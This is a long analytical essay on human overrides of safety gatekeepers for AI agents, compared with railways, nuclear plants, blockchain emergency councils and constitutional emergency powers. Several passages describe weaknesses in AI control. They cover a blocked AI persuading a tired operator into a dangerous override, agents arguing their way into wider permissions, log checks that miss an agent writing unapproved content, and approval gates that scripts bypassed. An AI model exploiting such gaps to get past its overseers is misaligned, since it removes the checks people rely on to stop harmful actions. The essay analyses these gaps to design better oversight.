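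A skill can be unverified, declared, tested or formally proved. An unverified skill needs approval for every irreversible action. A declared skill is one that a trusted signer has vouched will do only certain things, and the gate approves those automatically. A tested skill has also passed trials with agents prompted to be destructive. Metere calls the formally proved level aspirational.

Under these rules, nearly all of the reduction in human checking comes from the weakest form of verification, a signer vouching for the skill. After that, the gate no longer requires a human check of the skill's declared actions, and neither testing nor proof reduces the checks further. It would be safer to keep requiring checks for the most dangerous actions until the skill has at least passed the tests.

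Metere also forbids any switch that disables the gate, the log or the other main protections. A person may approve a single action but can't suspend the gate for an hour. This distinction is sensible if the gate works, but the pilots over Pamplona needed a way to turn off a protection that had gone wrong.

The paper is unclear about what happens when an agent tries something its skill never declared. In one passage the gate denies the action, and in another it sends the action to the approver, who may be a person. Under the first rule, an operator can't override the gate when a need arises that the skill's writer didn't foresee, which is when the operator is most likely to want to.

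Metere's best idea for reviewing overrides is to compare the log with what actually changed. After a run, software lists the changes and checks that each one matches an approved action in the log, and that each approved action matches a change. In 27,000 simulated runs, it flagged every injected fault and raised no false alarms. A comparison like this could have exposed the secret use of the bypass hose at Illiopolis, where the hose left no record. But the software checks only the type of action and its target, so if an operator approves a change to a file and the agent writes something else into that file, it finds no mismatch.

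### When the blocked agent can argue its case

An AI may be the first to notice an emergency and may know more about it than anyone in the control room, which is a good reason to let it request an override. But it may be able to argue just as well for a dangerous action as for a safe one.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Asking for a donation is different from asking a trained engineer to open a spillway, and the engineer can check some of the claims against a gauge. Even so, an override shouldn't depend on a tired person's ability to resist a very persuasive AI.

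He and Yu let a blocked agent return to the admission service, but only a human can sign an override. They don't describe what the human reads before signing. In Metere's design, the agent includes its reasoning in the request, which could help an approver understand the request or mislead them. Metere recognizes this danger in another part of the design, and chose fixed verification levels because a sliding trust score would let an agent "argue itself into permission gradients".

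It might be better for the gatekeeper to write the override request. Each time it blocked an urgent action, it would send the operator a notice in a fixed format, with the proposed action, the rule that failed, a counterexample if there was one, and the time left to decide. The AI could add nothing to the notice. The operator would then look at evidence the AI doesn't control, such as footage from a camera on the river. The operator would miss some correct overrides, because the AI might have noticed something the format had no place for.

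Operators could record their own judgement before seeing the AI's explanation. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research and practice, Jarmak (2026) describes an experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested measures of this kind on 199 people. Unlike explanations, the measures reduced over-reliance on AI, but they did not eliminate it, and people gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. Over-reliance may do more harm in an emergency. In a study of pathologists that Jarmak also cites, time pressure made errors from trusting the machine more severe, though not more frequent.

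Jarmak wants the record of any bypass to show who was responsible, why they did it, how far the exception went, what they knew when they decided, and what has to happen next. For an AI's gatekeeper, the record should also include everything the AI told the operator. Otherwise a reviewer could see that the operator made a mistake but not what caused it.

### What Article 14 requires

The designers of these gates could choose whether to include an override, but the AI Act will limit that choice in the European Union.

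Article 14 of the Act, as published in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves much room for argument.

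The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't specify who those people are.

Article 14 requires the means to override but doesn't excuse anyone from other laws. If a dam's licence forbids opening the spillway, an engineer who opens it with a compliant override could still be breaking the law. The American rule for nuclear operators is nearly the reverse, because it permits them to break the licence but doesn't require a device for doing so.

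High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and the companies that provide and use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That seems short, given that investigators changed their minds about Chernobyl six years after the accident. The general logging duty doesn't require a reason for each override or an outside review. The Act separately requires reports of serious incidents, but an improper override that harmed nobody would probably not count as one. Such an override can still be a warning, as the unauthorised use of the hose at Illiopolis was two months before the explosion.

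These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

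One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment's changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. For overrides, vagueness may be the greater problem, since an engineer can learn very little about what to build from the phrase "appropriate and proportionate".

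Infrastructure that lasts for decades may stay exempt from the new requirements for much longer. A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private water company could therefore install a gatekeeper with no override in 2029 if the model had been on the market since 2027.

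### Would a gatekeeper have to be overridable?

The Act doesn't mention gatekeepers, so any answer is an interpretation, and no court has yet had to apply these duties.

Annex III covers AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the 2026 definition, a safety component is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. A gatekeeper for an AI that runs a drinking-water reservoir fits this description well. A gatekeeper for a dam that only prevents floods is a harder case, because flood control isn't on the list.

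The proof checker is part of a larger system that includes an AI controller, whose failure could also endanger people. A provider might object that the checker itself isn't AI, because it applies fixed rules that people wrote, while the Act's definition of an AI system depends on the ability to infer outputs from inputs. That may be right about the checker on its own, but separating it from the controller on paper shouldn't make much difference to the engineer, because the spillway is closed either way.

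If a refusal counts as an output, Article 14 read literally requires that a person be able to override it. There are two good arguments against requiring this. First, oversight under Article 14 exists to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider could argue that an override which added more risk than it removed would not be appropriate. Second, the Act requires high-risk systems to resist tampering, and an attacker can try to use any override.

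The other argument is that Article 14 lets a person decide not to use the system at all. An engineer who switches off the AI and opens the spillway by hand disregards its output without anyone having to admit an unproved action from the AI. Giving the engineer that ability may well be enough to comply.

Article 14 therefore most plausibly requires that somebody have a practical way to open the spillway, whether by a hand-operated wheel or an override. A system with neither would be very hard to reconcile with the article. The requirement would matter most where manual controls have disappeared, as they may in the places ARIA is targeting. A stop button wouldn't solve the problem there, because a dam with its spillway shut isn't safe during a flood.

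### Can people do what the law expects of them?

The law can give people the power to override, but they may not use it well. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Of these, 23 were passed or proposed laws and eight were guidance. The other ten concerned American tools that estimate the risk posed by criminal defendants or help decide which families to investigate for child neglect. Green compared what each document expected of people with research on how people use algorithms.

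Green found that the vast majority of the research suggests people can't reliably perform any of the functions that oversight policies prescribe. The policies also do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to a junior employee. Green's examples include the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which called human oversight "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to rights and safety.

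The point about blame applies outside government too. Pachl criticised the Bad Aibling trial on similar grounds, and an engineer who can override a gatekeeper could be blamed as the signaller was.

Green's evidence has limits for this purpose. Green found the 41 documents through searches, news stories and academic literature, so they aren't a random sample. More importantly, the study is mostly about officials such as judges and social workers, who have to assess an algorithm's prediction about a person. It is much harder to check whether a defendant will commit another crime than whether a river is full.

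Jarmak similarly argues that Green's negative conclusion may not apply to software, because a programmer reviewing an AI's work can inspect the exact change, run tests and delay the decision. This argument is persuasive for ordinary code review but less so for emergencies, when the operator often can't delay.

Jarmak also accepts Green's view that whoever deploys the system bears the burden of proof, and adopts four conditions for an effective human gate from a framework by Sterz and colleagues. The person must be able to change what happens, see the relevant evidence, decide freely and be prepared for the task. Nobody has shown by experiment that these conditions are sufficient, but they help find faults. Two of Jarmak's own gates had faults. Missing components let scripts bypass an approval queue, and the other gate stopped enforcing its rule when a program it needed was absent.

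When wrong blocks are rare, even a fairly good operator's overrides can be mostly mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 100 blocks are wrong, and an operator overrides eight of those 10 but also overrides 18 of the 90 that were right. The operator has judged 80% of each kind correctly, yet 18 of the 26 overrides are mistakes. If 50 of the 100 blocks were wrong, the same operator would make 40 correct overrides and 10 mistaken ones. Whether the override is worth having also depends on the stakes, since one correct override might save a town.

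Green doesn't want governments to give up on human oversight altogether. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

A dam operator could produce such evidence by running simulator drills that mix right and wrong blocks, set realistic time limits and include an AI that sometimes argues for the wrong action. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a test like this, but the unfinished standards could. If engineers did no better than chance, the operator would have good reason to keep the manual controls, improve the gatekeeper's explanations or give the decision to somebody else.

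## Blockchain emergency councils and the question of who really governs

Gates for AI agents are so new that people have little experience overriding them in a real emergency. People who run blockchains have faced a similar problem for a decade. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which accept a transaction only if it follows fixed rules. For example, money can't leave an account without a digital signature made with the account's private key. Many blockchains also run smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out automatically. Developers have formally verified some of these contracts, including the one that takes deposits from validators, who approve Ethereum's transactions.

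Early supporters hoped that code like this would replace the judgement of bankers and officials. But on many blockchains a group of people can still overrule the code in an emergency, and several groups have done so to take back stolen money. Because their votes and transactions are public, these cases are a good test of whether the people who can override the rules really govern.

The argument goes back to Ethereum in 2016. That June an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. Some people argued that the transfers should stand because the network had accepted every one of the attacker's transactions as valid. Most of the community disagreed, and in July they switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused to install it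 and kept the original ledger going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

### Sui and the Cetus theft

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest decentralised exchange on Sui, a newer blockchain. Chainflow, which runs a Sui validator, attributes the theft to an arithmetic overflow, a number too big for its allotted memory. A faulty check missed it, so the attacker could deposit almost nothing and get credit for an enormous deposit. According to Blockworks, a co-founder of Mysten Labs, which developed Sui, stressed that the fault was in Cetus' program and not in Sui itself.

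Sui's validators quickly froze about $162 million of the stolen money. They changed a configuration file so that their computers would reject transactions from the attacker's accounts, which Blockworks notes took neither a vote nor a change to the protocol. A Sui transaction needs approval from validators with more than two thirds of the stake (the tokens that holders have pledged behind them), so validators with just over a third can block any account's transactions if they agree to.

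Freezing the money meant refusing transactions that the rules allowed. Returning it required an override, because the network would have to accept transactions that the attacker hadn't signed. Mysten Labs proposed a feature that would let selected transactions skip the signature check, but withdrew it within hours after a backlash.

A few days later Cetus asked for a vote, and the Sui Foundation, which supports the network's development, agreed to organise one. The proposed software would let a specified address act as each of the attacker's two accounts, for one specified transaction per account. That is about as narrow as an override can be, although the Foundation would write and publish the transactions only after deciding which wallet would receive the money.

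Validators voted in proportion to their stake, and the Foundation excluded its own stake to stay neutral. To pass, the proposal needed more yes than no votes and participation from more than half of the stake. Voting began on 27 May and could last a week, but it closed after two days because validators with 90.9% of the stake had voted yes. In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson compared the vote with the one over The DAO, which had split Ethereum's community.

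The vote gave token holders less control than readers might infer from the 90.9% figure. They could choose whether to return the money, but not whether to freeze it, because the validators had already frozen it. If the vote had failed, the money would have stayed frozen in the attacker's accounts, so the ballot had no option for returning to the ordinary rules. Token holders who disagreed with their validator might have had only two days to move their stake to another one.

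The returned money went into a wallet that needed four of six keys to make a payment. Cetus, the Foundation and OtterSec, a security auditor, held two each. The plan was for Cetus to propose payments and OtterSec to check them against the published recovery plan, while the Foundation would sign only if another signer was unable to. But any two of the three could make a payment, so Cetus and the Foundation, which was also lending Cetus money for the recovery, could have made one that OtterSec had refused to sign. Nothing suggests that they did. Still, the wallet did not enforce OtterSec's check, which relied on the other two following the plan. A gatekeeper's designers could easily make the same mistake when dividing up override keys.

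### Arbitrum's Security Council

Unlike Sui, whose validators improvised, Arbitrum has a standing body for emergencies. Arbitrum One is a blockchain that processes transactions cheaply and relies on Ethereum to settle them. Holders of its token, ARB, govern it by voting and are collectively known as the Arbitrum DAO.

*The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* makes the ordinary process for changing the software slow by design. A vote lasts at least two weeks and is followed by several waiting periods, so that anyone who objects can withdraw their money before the change takes effect. The process normally takes at least 42 days.

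Nine of the 12 members of the Security Council can change any of the chain's software immediately, but they must not do this "except in a true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that threatens the chain's integrity, confidentiality or availability. Afterwards they must publish a report explaining what they did and why it was justified.

The Council can also make routine changes without a vote, but these must still go through the waiting periods. Routine changes used to need seven signatures, and ChainSecurity audited the change that raised the number to nine. An emergency action therefore needs no more signatures than a routine change. Its only extra power is to skip the waiting periods, and the Council itself decides when a situation is serious enough to skip them.

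Token holders elect half of the Council every 12 months, so a full term is about two years. The constitution discourages electing more than three members from one organisation, because four could block any action. Token holders can abolish the Council by a simple majority if enough of them vote, though removing one member early takes five sixths of the votes.

The token holders thus formally outrank the Council. But abolishing the Council would take about six weeks, and nine of its members could replace the voting software in one transaction. Replacing it would flagrantly breach the constitution, and the members have shown no sign of wanting to do so. Still, the token holders' control depends on the members' willingness to obey a written rule.

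### What the Council has done

The Council has published reports on several emergencies. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* covers one in 2024, and Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) covers another a year later. In 2026 it acted three more times:

| Date | Action | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Fixed flaws that could have stopped ordinary users from making transactions | Not stated |
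| 13 October 2025 | Fixed a software bug that had appeared on a test network | About two hours after the Council heard of it |
| 20 April 2026 | Froze 30,766 ether from the KelpDAO theft | After a theft the previous weekend |
| 24 May 2026 | Closed a flaw that threatened the token holders' own powers | About 66 hours after the Council heard of it |
| 30 October 2026 | Froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB from the Binance theft | About four hours after the theft began |

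The 2024 and 2025 actions repaired faulty software, as most people would expect an emergency power to do. The April freeze responded to a theft, at a time when Arbitrum's own software was working correctly. North Korean hackers had drained about $292 million from a bridge that KelpDAO used to move assets between blockchains, and some of the money had passed through Arbitrum.

*Security Council Emergency Action* (Arbitrum Security Council, 2026), dated 21 April, explains the method. The Council replaced a contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send a transaction as if it came from someone else's account. It used this version to move the ether out of the thieves' account, then restored the original. It did all this in one indivisible step so that nobody else could use the new function. The freeze on Arbitrum was itself an override of the signature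 rule, whereas on Sui the freeze and the override were separate decisions made days apart.

The post gives a full technical account but no argument that the theft was a true security emergency for Arbitrum. It also puts the freeze at 11:26 p.m. New York time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. that day, so the freeze must have happened the evening before. The mistake did no harm because the blockchain keeps its own timestamps, a backup that the signaller's log at Bad Aibling lacked.

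In May the Council took emergency action to fix a flaw that threatened the authority of the token holders, who are supposed to control it. According to Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dated 24 May, anybody could have sent a message that removed the token holders' ability to carry out constitutional changes, including changes to the Council's powers. The danger was modest because the message would have spent seven days in a queue, where the Council could have stopped it, and the Council could also have restored the ability afterwards. But the slow route would have left the flaw open for weeks. The episode casts doubt on the view that the token holders are clearly in charge, because they would have needed the Council's help to get their authority back.

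The October freeze followed the theft of about $6.36 billion from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The Council used the April method again.

### Whether the freezes were right

Defenders of the freezes point first to the victims. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* describes their view that a system able to reclaim stolen money should do so, especially when the money is headed to a sanctioned state. The Council did not touch ordinary users' funds, and it let token holders decide whether to release the ether. The Council's existence was also public, as one token holder wrote in reply to the April post. Anyone who put money on Arbitrum could have read the constitution beforehand.

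They also have a good argument about speed. Robby Greenfield, who also replied to the Arbitrum Security Council, compared Arbitrum with Aave, a lending service affected by the same crisis. Aave had about $8 billion at risk, and its voting process was too slow for it to adjust its settings in time. The Binance theft suggests what happens without an override. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the issuers of two dollar-backed tokens froze about $1.8 billion in 40 minutes. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

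Critics object that the Council's power is much broader than the use it has made of it. Greenfield supported the April freeze, but pointed out that a council able to impersonate a thief's account can impersonate anybody's. The members' judgement, not the software, limits the power. Several others who approved of the freeze asked the Council to publish criteria for using the power again, including who may request it and what safeguards exist against abuse. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, an analysis by the law firm Travers Smith, called the decision "surprising and perhaps controversial".

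Critics also worry about neutrality. According to The Defiant's summary of their case, if the Council can freeze a North Korean hacker's money today, somebody can compel it to freeze anyone's tomorrow. Governments had no reason to ask for a freeze while nobody could interfere with transactions. Once the Council has shown that it can, it can no longer refuse such requests by saying it is unable to comply.

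On 30 April, ten days after the freeze, lawyers for people with American court judgments against North Korea issued a notice forbidding the Arbitrum DAO to move the ether. Gerstein posted the text in *[Constitutional] AIP*, a forum thread about releasing the ether. The judgments total about $877 million before interest. Disobeying the notice is punishable as contempt of court, but under the New York law the notice quotes, it binds a third party only if that party owes the debtor money or has possession or custody of the debtor's property. The Council had moved the ether to an address that the DAO controls, which gave the creditors a party to serve. Token holders then voted 90.96% in favour of releasing the ether to the recovery effort, but The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported that the court's restriction might block the transfer.

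The freezes seem to have done more good than harm, as their defenders argue, but the critics seem right that the Council should have published its criteria. Doing so would have had very little downside for the Council and would have made it easier to refuse requests that didn't meet them. An engineer known to hold a dam's override should expect similar demands from courts and ministers as well as from the AI.

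### Schmitt and the exception

People have long asked whether the holder of an emergency power is the true ruler. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt gave the best-known answer in *Political Theology* (1922): "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He was writing under the Weimar constitution, which let the president suspend basic rights in an emergency. In 1933 he joined the Nazi Party and became one of the regime's leading legal defenders.

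He argues that rules presuppose a normal situation. Nobody can list every emergency in advance or spell out what each will require, so a constitution can at most say who may act. That person has to decide both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. The ordinary rules apply only as long as this person allows them to, so the person stands above them even in quiet times, though this may not be apparent until an emergency.

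Much of this fits Arbitrum. The constitution requires a "true security emergency" and gives one example, but in April the Council decided both that a theft from someone else's bridge qualified and what the remedy should be. Even with a more detailed definition, somebody would still have had to decide whether the theft met it. The NRC came to a similar view when it declined to list the emergencies in which nuclear operators may break their licence conditions.

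But Schmitt's thesis is a poor way to find out who governs. By early May 2026 the Council had frozen the ether, the token holders had voted to release it, and a court notice had forbidden them to move it. The thesis doesn't settle which of the three was sovereign. If the answer is whoever prevails in the end, the thesis can't be wrong, and it doesn't help anyone predict who will prevail.

Schmitt also treats the decision as indivisible, but one person can declare an emergency, another can choose the response, and a third can reverse it or punish them both. An engineer who may open a spillway once, and must then justify it to a regulator, has decided on an exception without becoming sovereign. Schmitt would probably reply that the regulator is then the sovereign. If so, holding the override isn't enough to make someone sovereign.

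In 2016, people who rejected Ethereum's decision could also leave by staying on the old ledger, and no authority could make them join the new one. Arbitrum's waiting periods give users time to leave before an ordinary change, but not before an emergency one. People living below a dam have no similar way to avoid its operator's decisions, so a gatekeeper's override needs better controls than a blockchain's.

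### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, offers a more useful way to test the claim. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A chief executive who signs whatever the engineers recommend has formal authority but leaves real authority with the engineers.

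In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects or do nothing. Some of the projects are terrible for both of them, so neither would choose a project without knowing more about it. Each can make an effort to learn what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

A superior who succeeds picks the project that is best for her, which gives her a benefit *B*. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends the project that he likes best. She can't evaluate it, but she knows that their interests partly coincide, so on average it will give her some fraction *α* of *B*. This is better than nothing, and she accepts. If neither succeeds, they do nothing. Leaving out the cost of the effort, her expected benefit is:

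*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

The second term, (1 − *E*) × *e*, is the probability that the subordinate gets his way through real authority, although the superior could have overruled him every time. Suppose an operator has all of the formal authority but understands the situation in only 10% of emergencies, while the AI understands it in 90%. She has very little real authority, because she makes her own choice 10% of the time and follows the AI's 81% of the time. Nothing happens in the remaining 9%.

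A gatekeeper complicates this because the operator sees both the AI's proposal and the gatekeeper's refusal. In the model, the superior accepts the subordinate's favourite project because it is good for her on average, but an action that a gatekeeper has blocked may not be. Suppose that 95 out of 100 blocked actions would each do good worth 1, and the other five would each do harm worth 100. Approving one at random has an expected value of 0.95 − 5, or about −4, so an operator who cannot tell the good actions from the harmful ones should refuse.

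Her override then makes no difference, and the people who wrote the specification have the real authority. If she always approves instead, the AI has it. An uninformed person with an override button can do little more than choose whom to defer to.

This is a good reason to doubt that whoever can override is the real authority, as Arbitrum illustrates. In April, project contributors prepared the code for the freeze, and Council members verified it before signing. If the members had been unable to understand the code, the contributors would have been in control and the nine signatures would have added little. Council candidates tend to be security engineers, who can read such code. The May fix was also very easy to check, because it added a single test that rejected one particular message. When an override is that simple, the people who approve it can have real authority even in a hurry.

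Whoever raises the alarm has some of the control, because the Council can't act on a problem it hasn't heard of. The Arbitrum Foundation told the Council about the problem in 2024, in 2025 and in May 2026. Similarly, an AI or developer that decides which refusals reach a human shapes what the human can decide.

The token holders' position is weaker still. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that a vote on Binance's proposal to return the money to it passed the turnout threshold on 2 December, two days before it was due to close. The votes in favour came to 160.6 million ARB, out of roughly 10 billion in existence. According to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, three Binance companies promised to cover the Council's members, the Foundation and the main developer against legal claims, without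 limit. The members may well need this protection, but it would be better if it came from somebody with no interest in the money, since people who hold an override shouldn't come to expect protection from those who benefit from their decisions.

Aghion and Tirole also found a drawback to control. The more a superior investigates, the less her subordinate will, because he gains from investigating only when she hasn't already made up her mind. A superior may even benefit from being too busy to interfere. This matters less for an AI, whose effort probably doesn't depend on whether its decisions stand. But it could apply to the engineers who maintain the world model, who have less reason to correct it if operators routinely override its mistakes.

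### Letting someone else declare the emergency

Constitutional thinkers have tried to design emergency powers that don't make their holder the ruler. The Roman Republic divided the decision to appoint a dictator. The Senate judged whether a crisis called for one, and one of the two consuls, the elected heads of government, chose the person. The dictator had sweeping powers but couldn't appoint himself or serve more than six months.

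The dam could let the duty engineer override the gatekeeper only after the national flood-forecasting service declares an emergency. The forecasters would have no control over the spillway, and the engineer couldn't invent an emergency to justify an override. This rule would probably have prevented the disaster at Illiopolis, where there was no emergency to declare. Arbitrum has no such division, since the Council decides both whether there is an emergency and how to respond.

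The division is only useful if the two bodies use different evidence. If the forecasters and the gatekeeper rely on the same jammed gauge, they will both miss the flood. The forecasters also have to answer when called, which Waymo's hotline failed to do during the blackout. Some of the gatekeeper's mistaken blocks are too local for an outside body to notice.

Rome's version collapsed when the men who held the power could change its limits. Sulla became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, both backed by armies. An override timer has the same weakness if the person using the override can also edit the timer. Nine members of Arbitrum's Council could delete any expiry date that token holders wrote into its software. A gatekeeper's timer should therefore run on equipment that the override can't reach.

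A council itself can also have an expiry date. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain accounts readable names, has a security council with a two-year mandate. katherine.eth, in *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, asked token holders to elect eight successors before that mandate expired. The new council would have a tighter mandate, and members who exceeded it could be removed. The ENS council needs voters' approval to continue, whereas Arbitrum's Council continues unless voters abolish it.

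### Making each renewal harder

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to keep emergencies from continuing indefinitely. A president could act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack. A majority of the legislature would then have to approve the next two months, 60% the two months after that, then 70%, and 80% for every later extension. A frightened majority may be unwilling to end an emergency, so Ackerman's plan would let an increasingly small minority end it. South Africa's constitution has a milder rule, requiring a majority of the National Assembly for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60% for later ones.

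This would work well for suspending a gatekeeper. The duty engineer could suspend it alone for an hour. After that, she would need seven of 12 signatures for the rest of the day, eight for the next day, and so on up to ten. Each renewal would also give the engineers a stronger reason to fix whatever was causing the gatekeeper to block actions wrongly.

But rising majorities do nothing about an action that is over in a minute, such as opening a spillway and flooding a house, because the harm is done before any vote to renew. The blockchain freezes also show that the default matters. Stolen ether stays frozen until token holders vote to release it, whereas under Ackerman's rule the freeze would lapse unless they kept voting for it, and the thieves would get the money back. Before adopting such a rule for a gatekeeper, designers need to know what happens when a suspension lapses. If it lapses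 during a flood, the gatekeeper might block the next step of a manoeuvre already under way.

This scheme also works poorly in a long emergency. If the world model is badly wrong and will take three months to rebuild, three holdouts out of 12 could restore the faulty gate. The high thresholds also restrain only contested decisions. The Sui vote and Arbitrum's vote in May both got over 90% support, enough for even Ackerman's last step, because almost nobody wanted to side with the thieves.

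### Breaking the rule openly

Legal scholar Oren Gross opposed writing emergency exceptions into the law because they tend to spread into ordinary times. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposed that officials who face a catastrophe may break the law if they believe it necessary, but must say publicly what they did. The public then decides whether to punish the act or ratify it, for instance through the legislature or a jury. Not knowing the outcome in advance should discourage officials from breaking the law lightly. Abraham Lincoln did something similar in 1861, when he enlarged the army without Congress's approval and then asked Congress to ratify it, which it did.

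The nuclear operator's legal right to break the rules in an emergency is nearly the opposite of Gross's model, because operators know beforehand that a reasonable departure is lawful. The Sui case is closer to Gross's model. Validators froze the money first and held a vote afterwards, although the vote was about returning the money and not about the freeze.

For a gatekeeper, Gross' approach would mean having no authorised override. An engineer who was sure the gate was wrong would break in, report herself and accept the consequences. But the designers would have to leave her a way in on purpose, such as a lever behind a seal, and everyone would know what it was for. In practice, they would have built an override without authorising anyone to use it.

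Some engineers would then let the town flood rather than risk prison, just as some Norwegian hospital staff avoided reading records they needed because their access would be logged. Engineers who did act might be judged mainly by the outcome. If the rain stopped an hour after the engineer flooded the house, people might condemn her decision even though it was right given the forecast she had.

Public ratification is also a poor safeguard for a minority. In the dam example, the town's 2,000 people would vote on whether the engineer was right to flood a house with four people in it. They would almost certainly approve, and probably just as readily if she could have saved everyone by acting an hour earlier. The family's claim would need a court, or some other reviewer that doesn't decide by popular vote.

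## The cases compared: who may override, what is recorded and how often it goes wrong

Arbitrum's Security Council needs nine signatures to override its blockchain's ordinary rules, while a single German signaller can override a railway interlocking. Most of the other cases are closer to the railway's single-person override.

| Case | Who may override | Second person? | What it disables | How long | Record | Reviewer | What limits the harm |
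|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant (Illiopolis, 2004) | An operator | A supervisor had to agree, but not to be there | The pressure interlock on one valve | Until someone removed the hose | None | Nobody, unless something went wrong | Nothing |
| Railway (German substitute signal) | The signaller | No | The technical checks on one train's route | One train | A counter and the signaller's log | Investigators, after an accident | Since 2018, the first train runs on sight |
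| Airliner (A321, since 2014) | The pilots | No | Stall protection and some other limits | No set limit | Flight recorder | Investigators, after an incident | The remaining limits and the pilots' skill |
| Nuclear plant | A senior operator or a superior | No | Licence conditions, not equipment | While the emergency requires it | A call within an hour, then a written report | The NRC | Legal conditions on use |
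| Hospital | The clinician | Not for records; a pharmacist for some drug orders | Limits on access, or a block on an order | One record or order | Software log, usually with a reason | The hospital; in Australia also a national agency | Staff can stop a drug, but can't undo a look at a record |
| Robotaxi | Remote staff | No | The wait at a dark traffic signal | One crossing | The company's logs | State regulators, after the blackout | The car still drives itself |
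| Gate for AI agents (He and Yu) | An operator with an emergency key | Not specified | The certificate check | One change | An alert and a permanent log entry | Not specified | A separate emergency policy |
| Blockchain (Arbitrum) | Nine of 12 Council members | Yes | The waiting periods, and potentially any rule in the software | No set limit | Public transactions and a report | Token holders | Token holders can release frozen money |

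One person is usually enough to authorise an override because time is so short. Arbitrum's Council had between two and 66 hours in the emergencies for which it reported a response time, and the signaller at Bad Aibling had minutes. The nuclear rule is a partial exception because an ordinary operator has to ask someone with a higher licence, who is normally close by.

Most of these overrides cover a single action, which is good design, but their effects can last much longer. The signaller's reset at Dieburg took a moment and endangered a train half an hour later. None of the eight has a timer that restores the protection if people forget to. Other bypasses at Illiopolis had the same weakness. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found a toggle switch that turned off the plant's gas detection, and only the switch's position showed that the detectors were off.

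Records are much more common than reviews. Seven of the eight overrides leave some trace, but only the nuclear rule requires every use to be reported quickly to an outside body with the power to punish. Australia's agency also asked providers about each emergency access to a health record, but some didn't answer.

The last column is the weakest. The railway's speed rule protects people even when the signaller is wrong, because the driver can still stop, but most of the other entries depend on somebody judging the situation correctly. A rule that allows overrides only in an emergency does little to restrain an operator who wrongly believes there is one.

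The companies made overriding harder or slower after Illiopolis and Bad Aibling, where the override was the mistake, while the authorities made it easier after Pamplona and Three Mile Island, where the restriction was the problem. Both reactions were reasonable, but an organisation that learns only from its latest accident may overcorrect.

None of the cases gives a reliable rate of mistaken overrides. At Bad Aibling, two of the 12 uses in three months were mistaken, but investigators counted the uses only because two trains had collided. There is no count for Illiopolis. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed three accidents at other PVC plants between 1961 and 1980 in which the wrong reactor was emptied, killing five people in total, but nobody knows how often workers went to the right reactor. The calculations below therefore use invented numbers.

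### How much risk overrides add

Suppose a gatekeeper guarantees that each action it admits causes harm with probability at most *e*. A share *r* of all actions are overrides, and each override causes harm with probability *h*. The probability that an action picked at random causes harm is then at most:

(1 − *r*) × *e* + *r* × *h*, which is no more than *e* + *rh*

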